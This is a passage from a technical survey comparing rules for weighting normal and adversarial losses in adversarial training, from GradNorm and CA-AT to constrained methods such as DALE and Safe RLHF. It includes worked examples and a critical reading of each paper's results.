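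The ratio is also near 1 both for an objective that is stuck and for one that is finished. It becomes erratic when losses are close to zero. If the loss on a well-learned refusal moves from 0.01 to 0.02 while the normal ratio is 0.95, the adversarial objective gets 1.48 times its starting weight because of a change that hardly matters. When losses are negative, the ratio rises as the objective improves. An adversarial loss like CAT's that falls from −0.6 to −1.2 has a ratio of 2, so the formula treats it as a loss that has doubled.

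The formula is almost the same as Dynamic Weight Averaging, which *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (Liu, Johns and Davison, 2018) introduced for image tasks. Dynamic Weight Averaging has no hand-set starting weights, uses the average losses of the last two completed epochs, and makes the weights of K tasks add up to K. Jia and colleagues instead use the loss of the current epoch, but their published algorithm sets the weights before that epoch is over. An implementation therefore has to estimate that loss, perhaps with a running average.

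Liu and colleagues compared Dynamic Weight Averaging with equal weights and with uncertainty weighting (described below) on indoor photographs. These are results for three of their network designs:

| Network | Weighting | Object labelling (higher is better) | Depth error | Surface angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Equal | 15.89 | 0.649 | 33.69° |
| Split | Uncertainty | 15.86 | 0.604 | 32.33° |
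| Split | Dynamic Weight Averaging | 16.92 | 0.613 | 32.34° |
| Cross-Stitch | Equal | 14.71 | 0.648 | 33.56° |
| Cross-Stitch | Uncertainty | 15.69 | 0.628 | 32.69° |
| Cross-Stitch | Dynamic Weight Averaging | 16.11 | 0.592 | 32.34° |
| Their own design | Equal | 17.72 | 0.591 | 31.44° |
| Their own design | Uncertainty | 17.67 | 0.593 | 31.25° |
| Their own design | Dynamic Weight Averaging | 17.15 | 0.596 | 31.60° |

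Dynamic weights helped the two weaker networks. On the best network, which has separate attention modules for each task, equal weights did about as well as either alternative. The benefit of a weighting rule can thus depend on how well the network can separate the tasks. Fine-tuning a language model on normal and adversarial losses usually doesn't allow this separation, since both objectives use the same parameters.

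### What learning-speed weights did for CLIP

ER-APT, by Jia and colleagues, defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", that fits it best. ER-APT keeps CLIP's parameters fixed and trains only a few extra vectors, called prompts, that are fed into its image and text encoders. The normal loss is cross-entropy on clean images. The adversarial loss is the KL divergence between the predictions on clean and attacked images, as in TRADES.

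The method also introduces a stronger attack search. It starts with nine altered versions of each image, moves each one along its gradient and keeps the three with the highest loss. It then adds three noisy copies and three blends of those three, and repeats. Training lasts five or ten epochs, and the weights stay at 1.0 and 1.5 for the first two, so the rule sets the weights for the remaining three or eight.

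The main comparison is with FAP, an earlier prompt-training method with constant weights of 1.0 and 1.5. Averages over 11 image collections, with 16 training images per class, were:

| Test classes | FAP, clean | ER-APT, clean | FAP, attacked | ER-APT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 70.52% | 71.76% | 38.05% | 41.81% |
| New | 49.58% | 53.88% | 21.86% | 26.29% |

The gains are larger on new classes, which the method is designed to generalise to. When Jia and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on other datasets, the gains over the best earlier result were smaller, at 1.17 points on clean images and 1.31 under attack.

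Their AutoAttack results are hard to interpret. AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, should lower accuracy more than PGD does, but FAP's accuracy on ImageNet is 22.90% under PGD and 41.87% under AutoAttack. Some table columns may be out of order, so ER-APT's average lead of 3.29 points under AutoAttack is weak evidence of greater robustness.

The improvement over FAP reflects both the new attack and the new weights. Jia and colleagues removed each part in turn and report that almost every measure fell, but by much more without the attack search. They show these results only as a bar chart and didn't test a range of other hand-set weights.

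Their test of the temperature is more informative, because a higher T moves the method closer to constant weights. The figures below are my averages over the three collections they tested:

| Temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strongest reaction) | 76.67% | 47.64% |
| 1 | 77.53% | 48.69% |
| 2 (weakest reaction) | 77.29% | 48.67% |

Halving how strongly the weights react (T = 2) did almost no harm, but doubling it made both measures worse. Jia and colleagues attribute the slightly lower score at T = 2 on one dataset to weights that adapt too little, but on another dataset T = 2 was the most robust setting by a point. If these differences are more than noise, they suggest that the hand-set starting weights were already close to a good mixture and that small corrections did no harm.

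### Gradient size

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, act on gradient length directly. Their method also takes account of learning speed, which it measures from the start of training. For each objective i, let G_i be the length of the gradient of w_i L_i. Let r_i be the loss as a fraction of its starting value, divided by the average of that fraction over all objectives. Each training step then works as follows:

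1. Compute every G_i and their average Ḡ. To save time, Chen and colleagues do this only for the last layer that the tasks share.
2. Set a target length for each gradient, Ḡ · r_i^α. The exponent α decides how much extra length a slow objective gets.
3. Adjust the weights by a gradient step on the total gap between actual and target lengths, Σ|G_i − Ḡ r_i^α|, with the targets held constant.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of objectives. This keeps the rule from changing the overall step size.

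Suppose the epoch in the example was the first, so the starting losses are 1.5 and 6.0. The loss fractions are 0.8 and 0.6 and their average is 0.7, which makes r 1.14 for the normal loss and 0.86 for the adversarial one. With both weights at 1, the gradient lengths are 1 and 5 and their average is 3. If α is 1, the targets are 3.43 and 2.57, so the normal gradient is too short and the adversarial one too long. A plain gradient step at a rate of 0.025 moves the weights to 1.025 and 0.875, and rescaling gives 1.08 and 0.92. If the gradients stayed as they are, the weights would settle at 1.74 and 0.26.

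With α = 0, the rule only equalises gradient lengths, regardless of learning speed, and the weights would settle at 1.67 and 0.33. The same mixture made both losses fall in the earlier example of effective weights.

A high α is risky in fine-tuning. The normal loss of a pre-trained model is already low and barely moves, for example from 1.2 to 1.18, while the loss on a refusal may quickly fall from 3.6 to 0.3. The normal loss is then at 0.98 of its starting value and the adversarial loss at 0.08. At α = 1.5, the value that Chen and colleagues used on photographs, the target for the normal gradient is 40 times as long as the target for the adversarial one. At α = 0.12, which they used for a synthetic problem with similar tasks, it is only a third longer. Developers who replace a loss weight with α therefore still have to choose its value carefully.

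On a collection of indoor photographs, GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks:

| Training | Depth error | Object labelling error | Surface angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 1.038 | 70.0 | 0.169 |
| Equal weights | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm (α = 1.5) | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| Constant weights, taken from GradNorm's averages | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

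The last row is the most relevant to the choice between dynamic and fixed weights. Chen and colleagues averaged each weight over a GradNorm run, then trained a new network with those averages as constants. The new network did slightly better than GradNorm on two tasks and slightly worse on the third, so most of the benefit here came from finding good constant weights rather than from changing them during training.

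### Learned uncertainty

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, let training choose the weights along with the model's parameters. Simply making the weights trainable would fail, because the easiest way to shrink a weighted sum is to shrink the weights to zero. Kendall and colleagues start from a probability model in which each task has its own noise level σ. For two cross-entropy losses, their approach gives

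$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}L_n + \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}L_a + \log\sigma_n + \log\sigma_a.$$

A large σ reduces the weight of a loss, and the logarithm penalises a large σ. The best σ for a given loss follows from setting the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{2L_i}{\sigma_i^3}+\frac{1}{\sigma_i}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_i^2 = 2L_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}=\frac{1}{2L_i}.$$

The weight is inversely proportional to the loss. For squared-error losses, the formula has an extra factor of ½, but the best weight is the same.

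With losses of 1.2 and 3.6, the best weights are 0.42 and 0.14, which are 75% and 25% of the total. ProEAT's rule reverses these shares. In practice, gradient steps move σ towards its best value. Kendall and colleagues train s = log σ², which keeps the weight e^(−s) positive. From s = 0, where both weights are 1, one step with a learning rate of 0.025 lowers them to 0.98 and 0.93.

Substituting the best σ back into the formula leaves a constant plus ½ log(L_n L_a), so training minimises the product of the two losses. Of the two models in the discussion of ProEAT, one has losses of 1.0 and 1.0 and the other has 0.2 and 1.7, which give products of 1.0 and 0.34. Uncertainty weighting therefore strongly favours the unbalanced model, whereas ProEAT's rule favours the balanced one.

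In adversarial fine-tuning, this formula causes problems when one loss gets close to zero. The cross-entropy gradient usually shrinks as the model learns a token, but dividing by twice the loss cancels this effect. The weighted gradient has size 0.25 at a refusal probability of 0.2 and 0.50 at 0.99. Training would therefore push a refusal harder once the model had memorised it, which could plausibly lead to over-refusal. If the adversarial loss can go below zero, as CAT's can, the formula has no minimum, because the weight on a negative loss can grow forever and the objective keeps falling as it does.

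The noise argument also fits poorly. An adversarial loss is high because an attacker picked the worst input, not because the correct answer is uncertain. The rule may still work as a heuristic, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that it will.

Kendall and colleagues compared learned weights with a grid of fixed ones on street scenes. When the network learned depth together with object classes, learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed mixture. When it learned depth together with the outlines of individual objects, the errors were 0.539 and 0.600. Some of the gain may come from faster training, because every run used the same learning rate and learned weights can change the overall size of the step as well as the balance between tasks. Chen and colleagues found that learned weights grew too large too quickly in their synthetic problem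 as the losses fell, and training soon deteriorated after a fast start.

### Gradient conflict

The rules so far multiply each gradient by some number and add the results, whatever the angle between them. Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training (CA-AT), which Xue and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2025, uses that angle. They consider ordinary accuracy the higher priority, so the method bends the adversarial gradient towards the normal one. Let φ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients and γ a trade-off factor that the developer chooses, such as 0.8. The update follows

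$$g_* = \begin{cases} g_a + \lambda^* g_n & \text{if } \varphi \le \gamma\\ g_n & \text{if } \varphi > \gamma\end{cases} \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_n\|}\cdot\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}-\varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

The formula adds just enough of the normal gradient to bring the cosine between the update and the normal gradient up to γ. At γ = 0.8, the update is never more than 37 degrees from the normal gradient. If the cosine between the two gradients is already above γ, the method uses the normal gradient alone.

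In the example, λ* is 8 and the update is (−4, 3) + 8 · (1, 0) = (4, 3). Its cosine with the normal gradient is 0.8, as intended. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the normal loss by about 0.4 but raises the adversarial loss by about 0.7.

In general, to first order, every step under this rule lowers the normal loss, but the adversarial loss falls only if φ is above −√(1−γ²), which is −0.6 for γ = 0.8. When the conflict is stronger than that, the method gives up robustness to protect ordinary accuracy. Xue and colleagues write that λ* grows as the conflict gets worse, but it grows only until φ falls to the same threshold, then shrinks.

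The CA-AT formula also produces no update when the gradients are exactly opposite, the same failure for which its paper criticizes weighted averages. For gradients of (1, 0) and (−5, 0), λ* is 5 and the sum is (0, 0). In the two-parameter toy model, CA-AT would also not move from (0, 1.5), where an equal mixture ends. From (0, 0), small CA-AT steps at γ = 0.8 lead to about (1.16, 1.21), where the normal loss is 0.38 and the adversarial loss is 5.29, up from 4.0 at the start. CA-AT's stopping point therefore depends on the starting point as well as on γ.

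Since g* is a weighted sum of the normal and adversarial gradients, CA-AT is a form of dynamic weighting, with a weight of 1 on the adversarial loss and λ* on the normal loss. (The paper puts λ* on the adversarial loss in its combined loss, which contradicts its update formula.) CA-AT is distinctive in recomputing the weight at every step from the geometry of the gradients.

The results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, look excellent at first. These are accuracies for a ResNet-18 network, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 unless stated otherwise:

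| Test | Equal mixture | CA-AT (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 82.39% | 86.59% |
| PGD | 47.03% | 74.42% |
| AutoPGD | 39.96% | 63.01% |
| Targeted FAB | 65.38% | 68.61% |
| Targeted FAB, changes up to 32/255 | 45.07% | 40.44% |
| Targeted AutoPGD, limit on total change | 53.27% | 53.56% |
| AutoAttack | Not listed | 35.17% |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. CA-AT's advantage is 27 points under plain PGD but almost disappears under some targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class. Its accuracy also drops from 74% under PGD to 35% under AutoAttack. Such a large gap is a common sign of gradient masking, in which training leaves the network just as easy to fool but makes its gradients less useful to an attacker.

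Xue and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking with Square, an attack that uses no gradients. CA-AT kept 73.44% accuracy under this attack, and the equal mixture kept 68.08%. But a network with no adversarial training kept 70.30%, more than the equal mixture, so the attack was evidently too weak to distinguish robust networks from ordinary ones. The true gain in robustness is probably much smaller than the gain measured with PGD.

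The comparison with fixed weights is better than in most of this literature because it includes a sweep. Xue and colleagues trained networks with five fixed weights and six values of γ, and plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, most CA-AT points were higher on both measures than the fixed-weight points, for three kinds of adversarial loss. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained image transformers using adapters, which are small added modules. CA-AT again did better, clearly on one model and slightly on the other, though this sweep had only three fixed weights. If masking inflated the accuracy under attack, it inflated these curves as well.

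### The same step under every rule

The table applies each rule to the example, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 so that the rules are comparable. The GradNorm row shows the weights GradNorm would settle at, and the learning-speed row assumes equal starting weights.

| Rule | Normal weight | Adversarial weight | Change in normal loss | Change in adversarial loss |
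|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to loss | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.275 | −1.775 |
| Learning speed (T = 1) | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.125 | −0.906 |
| Learned uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.025 | −0.325 |
| GradNorm (α = 0) | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.017 | −0.083 |
| GradNorm (α = 1) | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.035 | +0.022 |
| CA-AT (γ = 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.044 | +0.078 |

For the same model at the same moment, the rules put between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the weight on the normal objective. Both losses fall only when the normal weight is between 0.80 and 0.86, and only GradNorm with α = 0 gives a weight in that range. A different example would favour a different rule. Like a fixed weight, each rule builds in a preference between the objectives, but the preference is harder to see.

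### Cost and tests on language models

Learning-speed weights need two stored averages, and uncertainty weights need two extra trainable numbers, so both add almost no computation or memory at any model size. ER-APT takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to train as FAP, but Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to its attack search.

GradNorm and CA-AT need a separate gradient for each loss. In multi-task vision this means extra backward passes, since several tasks share one image. *M2H* (2025), a vision network for four tasks, uses Dynamic Weight Averaging partly for that reason. In adversarial training the two losses usually come from different inputs, and each needs its own pass anyway. Separating the gradients then adds little computation but does take memory. (A KL penalty, which involves both the clean and the attacked input, is an exception.)

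For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing a second full gradient at two bytes per number takes 16 GB. If training changes only 0.56% of the parameters, as in one of the CAT runs described earlier, it takes about 90 MB. Xue and colleagues write that CA-AT adds no overhead, but in their conclusion they recommend using it with adapters rather than full fine-tuning for large models, because of the gradient operations. GradNorm on a single layer adds even less overhead. Chen and colleagues measured about 5% more training time, though in a language model the balance at one layer may differ from the balance at other layers.

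Noise is also a problem for CA-AT, because language-model batches are often small and random variation between examples can be larger than the average gradient. If the noise in each gradient is three times as long as the signal, a true cosine of −0.8 is measured as about −0.08. CA-AT would then detect almost no conflict, and λ* would stay near 1.4 times the ratio of the gradient lengths. This would keep the relative length of the two gradients roughly constant, much like GradNorm with α = 0. With an optimizer such as Adam, the actual step may also fall outside the chosen angle.

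There is little evidence on language tasks. *Netmarble AI Center's WMT21 Automatic Post-Editing Shared Task Submission* (2021) used Dynamic Weight Averaging to balance subtasks in a system that corrects machine translations, with no adversarial loss. Recent work on chat models relates more closely to gradient conflict. One example is the 2025 gradient-surgery method for safe fine-tuning, but it protects the safety objective, whereas CA-AT protects the normal one.

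The GradNorm, uncertainty weighting and CA-AT experiments all used images, and the ER-APT experiments attacked the images given to CLIP. None tested a model that writes replies, so none measured over-refusal, the failure that a poor balance is most likely to cause in a chat model.

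## Can the balance be learned, or set by a constraint?

The rules described so far compute the weights from losses or gradients with a fixed formula. A training algorithm can instead learn the weights from held-out examples, learn them alongside the model's parameters, or adjust them until one loss meets a limit the developer sets.

### Learning the weights from held-out examples

Held-out examples can distinguish real resistance to attacks from memorisation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples*, use them to choose the weights. Their method, WETAR, trains a BERT classifier on ordinary texts only and gives each text its own weight. The attacked texts appear only in a validation set, next to clean ones. The ideal weights solve two nested problems:

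$$w^* = \arg\min_{w\ge 0}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

The inner problem trains a model with given weights w, and the outer problem looks for the weights whose model does best on the validation set. Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every candidate set of weights. WETAR instead makes one online step per batch:

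1. Give each training text in the batch a provisional weight ε_i, and write down the parameters that one gradient step with those weights would produce.
2. Compute how the validation loss at those parameters changes as each ε_i rises from zero. By the chain rule, this is −τ⟨g_i, g_val⟩, where τ is the learning rate, g_i the gradient of text i and g_val the gradient of the validation loss.
3. Set the weight to zero for every text that would raise the validation loss, and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
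4. Take the real gradient step with these weights.

A text's weight is therefore proportional to the inner product of its gradient and the validation gradient g_val, or zero if that product is negative. If g_val is (1, 1) and three texts have gradients (2, 0), (1, −3) and (0, 1), the inner products are 2, −2 and 1, and the normalized weights are 0.67, 0 and 0.33.

Xu and colleagues held out a tenth of the training data for validation and attacked it with TextFooler, either once before training (static) or every one or two epochs (refreshed). The table gives accuracy on clean texts and under TextFooler, averaged over three runs. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, and AG News contains news articles.

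| Training | SST-2 clean | SST-2 attacked | AG News clean | AG News attacked | MR clean | MR attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 5.6% | 94.3% | 19.6% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
| Embedding-space (FreeLB++) | 92.9% | 14.2% | 95.1% | 32.0% | 88.3% | 11.9% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 89.5% | 17.8% | 94.6% | 41.1% | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| WETAR, static | 92.9% | 26.2% | 94.1% | 47.7% | 86.6% | 30.4% |
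| WETAR, refreshed | 93.4% | 29.6% | 94.2% | 54.4% | 86.2% | 24.9% |

WETAR was the most robust method on all three datasets and lost at most one point of clean accuracy. It kept its advantage when the validation set was built with a different attack from the one used for testing. On MR, WETAR reached 32.1% accuracy under TextFooler using a static validation set built with BERT-Attack, another word-substitution attack.

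It is less clear that a learned balance explains the gain. Xu and colleagues were surprised that using a validation set of only clean texts also made the model more robust. They think the weights prevent overfitting, since many texts get a weight of zero. A control that dropped texts at random would test this, but their experiments did not include one.

WETAR comes closest to balancing two objectives in a combined run that weights both clean and attacked training texts. With a refreshed validation set, this run raised accuracy on SST-2 under the TextFooler attack to 49.4%, compared with 29.6% for WETAR alone and 17.8% for the attacked texts alone. The paper reports only accuracy under attack for this run, so its effect on the normal objective is unknown.

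Someone still has to choose the mix of clean and attacked examples in the validation set. In the previous section's example, the gradients were (1, 0) for the normal loss and (−4, 3) for the adversarial loss. If we apply WETAR's rule directly to these losses and assume that held-out gradients look the same, the adversarial objective gets all the weight when clean examples supply half of the validation loss. When they supply 84%, the normal objective gets a weight of 0.24 and the adversarial objective 0.76, and at 90% the normal objective gets all the weight. When the gradients conflict this strongly, the share of clean validation examples matters as much as a loss weight would. Xu and colleagues found little sensitivity to this share in their setting, though too many attacked texts hurt both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

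The WETAR paper estimates that the method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. The real figure may be higher, because the validation batches were eight times the size of the training batches. WETAR does save computation on attacks, because it needs them for only a tenth of the data.

### LAPO: a weight from validation wins and losses

A rule can also set the balance using outcomes on held-out examples instead of the losses. *LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning for language models, where training rewards correct answers to questions. It balances two models rather than normal and adversarial losses. At each token, it averages the logits of the model being trained with those of a frozen reference model, which gets weight α.

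After each training step, both the trained model alone and the mixture answer 100 validation questions. Let s₁ be the number that only the trained model gets right, and s₂ the number that only the mixture gets right. The new weight is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_2 - s_1 - 25}{35}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the mixture wins 30 questions and loses 5, α is 0.5. A tie gives 0.33, and 60 more wins than losses gives 0.73. Another rule sets α to 1 when the score is near zero but the reference model is more accurate than the trained one. This handles the case where the trained model's logits have grown so large that the reference model has little effect on the mixture. Generating the validation answers adds about 10% to the compute used to generate text.

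Gan and Zhu compared this rule with a constant α of 0.5, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on competition mathematics. On a knowledge test, the adaptive version of a 3-billion-parameter model scored "1–2 basis points" higher, which is at most 0.02 percentage points if the term has its usual meaning. The rule also has more settings than the constant. Gan and Zhu chose the offset of 25, the scale of 35 and the 100 questions because that combination worked best.

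LAPO is attractive for adversarial fine-tuning because of what it measures. A similar rule could count the harmful requests that newly succeed and the harmless ones that the model newly refuses, and so respond directly to over-refusal. But training would then have to include running attacks, which take far more compute than answering 100 questions.

### Weights trained together with the model

Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, make the weights trainable. They start from the observation that the adversarial loss already contains the normal loss. Suppose an embedding-space attack takes k steps, and step t shifts the input by δ_t = s·g_t, where s is the step size and g_t the gradient of the loss at that point. A first-order Taylor expansion says that step t raises the loss by about δ_t · g_t, which equals ‖δ_t‖²/s.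 Adding up the steps gives

$$L\Big(x+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\delta_t\Big) \;\approx\; L(x) + \frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|^2.$$

With a step size of 0.1 and gradients of length 2 and 3, the two shifts have lengths 0.2 and 0.3. They add 0.4 and 0.9 to the normal loss of 0.5, so the adversarial loss is about 1.8.

Zhu and colleagues then weight the parts:

$$J = L(x) + \frac{\beta}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t\|\delta_t\|^2, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1,\; w_t \ge 0$$

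Training the weights to lower J, with no other constraint, would push them all to zero. To prevent this, the weights must add up to 1. They are also trained to raise J while the model's parameters are trained to lower it, so the weights act as part of the attacker.

This also limits what the weights can balance. In the example with β = 2, equal weights give 1.8, the same as the original attack. Maximising J puts all the weight on the second step, which gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.3. Learning the weights has strengthened the attack and reduced the share of the normal loss. The constant β sets the balance between the normal and adversarial parts. Zhu and colleagues chose its value to match the method they were extending and left other values for future work.

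The published algorithm also lists no step that normalises the weights to sum to 1. It starts every weight at 1, so they add up to k. If the code applied these weights with β = k, the perturbation would begin k times too large. The code may normalise them in a step that the paper omits.

Zhu and colleagues added trainable weights to three embedding-space methods for BERT. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy under TextFooler changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

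| Original method | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (loss after the last step) | +3.10 | +5.50 | +0.81 | +1.50 |
| FreeLB (average loss over the steps) | +5.71 | +2.20 | −0.68 | −0.23 |
| TA-VAT (token-level perturbations) | +6.53 | +5.86 | −1.70 | −2.44 |

The gains on SST-2 are consistent, but four of the six results on IMDB and AG News are declines. Three of TA-VAT's QNLI figures match its SST-2 figures to two decimal places, so the QNLI gain may reflect a copying error. Training time increased by 1–3% for PGD and 18–20% for the other two methods.

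### Minimising one loss under a limit on the other

A developer may know how much robustness the model needs but not which weight would produce it. The natural formulation is then

$$\min_\theta L_n(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_a(\theta) \le c,$$

where c is a limit on the adversarial loss. The standard way to solve it introduces a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[L_n(\theta) + \lambda\,(L_a(\theta) - c)\big]$$

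If the limit is broken, L_a − c is positive and the maximum over λ is infinite, so no such model can be the solution. If the model meets the limit, the best λ is zero or the product is zero, and only the normal loss remains. The expression is therefore the same problem as before. Training approximates it by alternating a step up in λ with a step down in θ. The derivative with respect to λ is L_a − c, which gives

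$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(L_a - c)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L_n + \lambda \nabla L_a),$$

with ρ as the learning rate of the multiplier. This is dynamic weighting with a weight of 1 on the normal loss and λ on the adversarial loss. The adversarial weight rises while the limit is broken and falls otherwise.

This example reuses the two-parameter toy model, starting at (0, 0) with an adversarial loss of 4. The limit is 3, the starting multiplier is 1, ρ = 1 and η = 0.2.

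| Step | Adversarial loss before | Multiplier | New (a, b) | Normal loss after | Adversarial loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1 + 1.00 = 2.00 | (−0.40, 1.00) | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2 − 1.22 = 0.78 | (−0.17, 1.16) | 2.37 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 0.78 − 0.97 → 0 | (0.26, 1.12) | 1.51 | 2.95 |

The first step breaks the limit and doubles the multiplier. The model then becomes more robust than required, so the multiplier falls to its floor of zero. After further swings, the run settles at a multiplier of 0.68, an adversarial loss of exactly 3 and a normal loss of 1.40.

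ProEAT's weights depend on how large the losses are, whereas the multiplier depends on how far and for how long one loss has missed its target. The multiplier keeps changing until the loss meets that target. It also works with negative losses, which break ProEAT's formula. For example, if the limit is −2 and the loss is −3, the multiplier falls. It therefore suits CAT's away term, which has no lower bound.

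### A test on images, with the roles reversed

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) introduces DALE, a method that minimises the adversarial loss while keeping the normal loss below a limit. The multiplier on that constraint becomes the weight on the normal loss. "Semi-infinite" refers to treating the attack as infinitely many constraints, one for each permitted change to each input. This leads DALE to sample perturbations at random, with more probability on those that cause a higher loss, instead of searching for a single worst one.

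Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a limit might be better than a penalty. Ordinary learning theory bounds how far the weighted sum of losses can drift on new data, but not how far each loss can. They prove that their constrained problem has a solution whose normal loss on new data exceeds the limit by only a small term, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof assumes a convex loss and a model that can meet the limit with room to spare. It also shows only that such a solution exists, and training may find a different network.

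On CIFAR-10, the multiplier behaved as in the toy model. It rose for several epochs while the normal loss was above the limit and then declined. Robey and colleagues also ran DALE with the multiplier frozen at ten different values, an unusually direct test of the dynamic part:

| Training | Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALE, limit on normal loss | 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
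| DALE, limit on normal loss | 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, limit on normal loss | 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight on normal loss | 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight on normal loss | 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed weight on normal loss | 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed weight on normal loss | 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None given | 80.7% | 49.6% |

They conclude that DALE's robustness relies on updating the multiplier, but the table does not support this. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 beat the strictest limit on both measures. The looser limits reached higher accuracy under attack, but 0.1 was the lowest fixed weight tested, and robustness was still rising as the weight fell. A weight of 0.05 might have matched the looser limits.

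### Safe RLHF and its successors

Language models met multipliers mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm and trained two scoring models on them, a reward model R and a cost model C. A reply with a positive cost counts as harmful. The language model then solves

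$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where d sets how strict the limit is. A multiplier λ weights the cost, and training updates it from a moving average of recent costs. This is not adversarial training, since no search looks for the worst version of each prompt. From the second round of training, though, researchers did write attacks against the current model and add the successful kinds to the prompts.

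Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of replies from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Each round used new data and new attack prompts, which must account for part of the improvement.

The better evidence on the multiplier is Safe RLHF's comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated Safe RLHF higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Few papers on dynamic weighting include a sweep like this, but it has gaps near the best fixed weights, with nothing tested between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

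Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to apply to every reply, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the stricter version. The average can meet the limit even when some replies exceed it. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

Later methods change different parts of the recipe:

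- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Its method, according to a survey in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the multiplier to models that also take images, and divides the combined loss by 1 + λ. A rising multiplier then shifts the balance without also lengthening the step.
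- Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, train two models where Safe RLHF needs three, and prove bounds on how far the result can break its limit.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) is closer to the formulation with a normal loss and a limit. It trains a detector of false statements in model output by minimising the classification loss, subject to limits on how much the prediction may change when the text is reworded. Each limit has its own multiplier, updated as above.

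Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, address the averaging problem by setting a limit for every example. For safety, they keep a small language model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model, while requiring the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless prompt. The second limit directly constrains over-refusal, which a normal loss on ordinary instructions can miss. Each training example gets its own multiplier, much like the dual variables that put extra weight on the hardest examples. Hounie and colleagues report fewer severe violations across three tasks, with performance largely intact.

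### Does a limit remove the tuning?

Fu and Wang found that one fixed weight produced very different balances on six models. If the developer sets a limit instead, training finds the weight for each model. But in well-behaved problems, each limit corresponds to one optimal multiplier, as *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) notes in its work on training language models to write database queries. In the toy model, a limit of 3 and a fixed weight of 0.68 lead to the same point. Choosing a limit therefore chooses a weight indirectly, and a sweep over limits traces the same trade-off curve as a sweep over weights. In DALE's results, clean accuracy varies by four points across the three limits, so the developer still has to choose among them.

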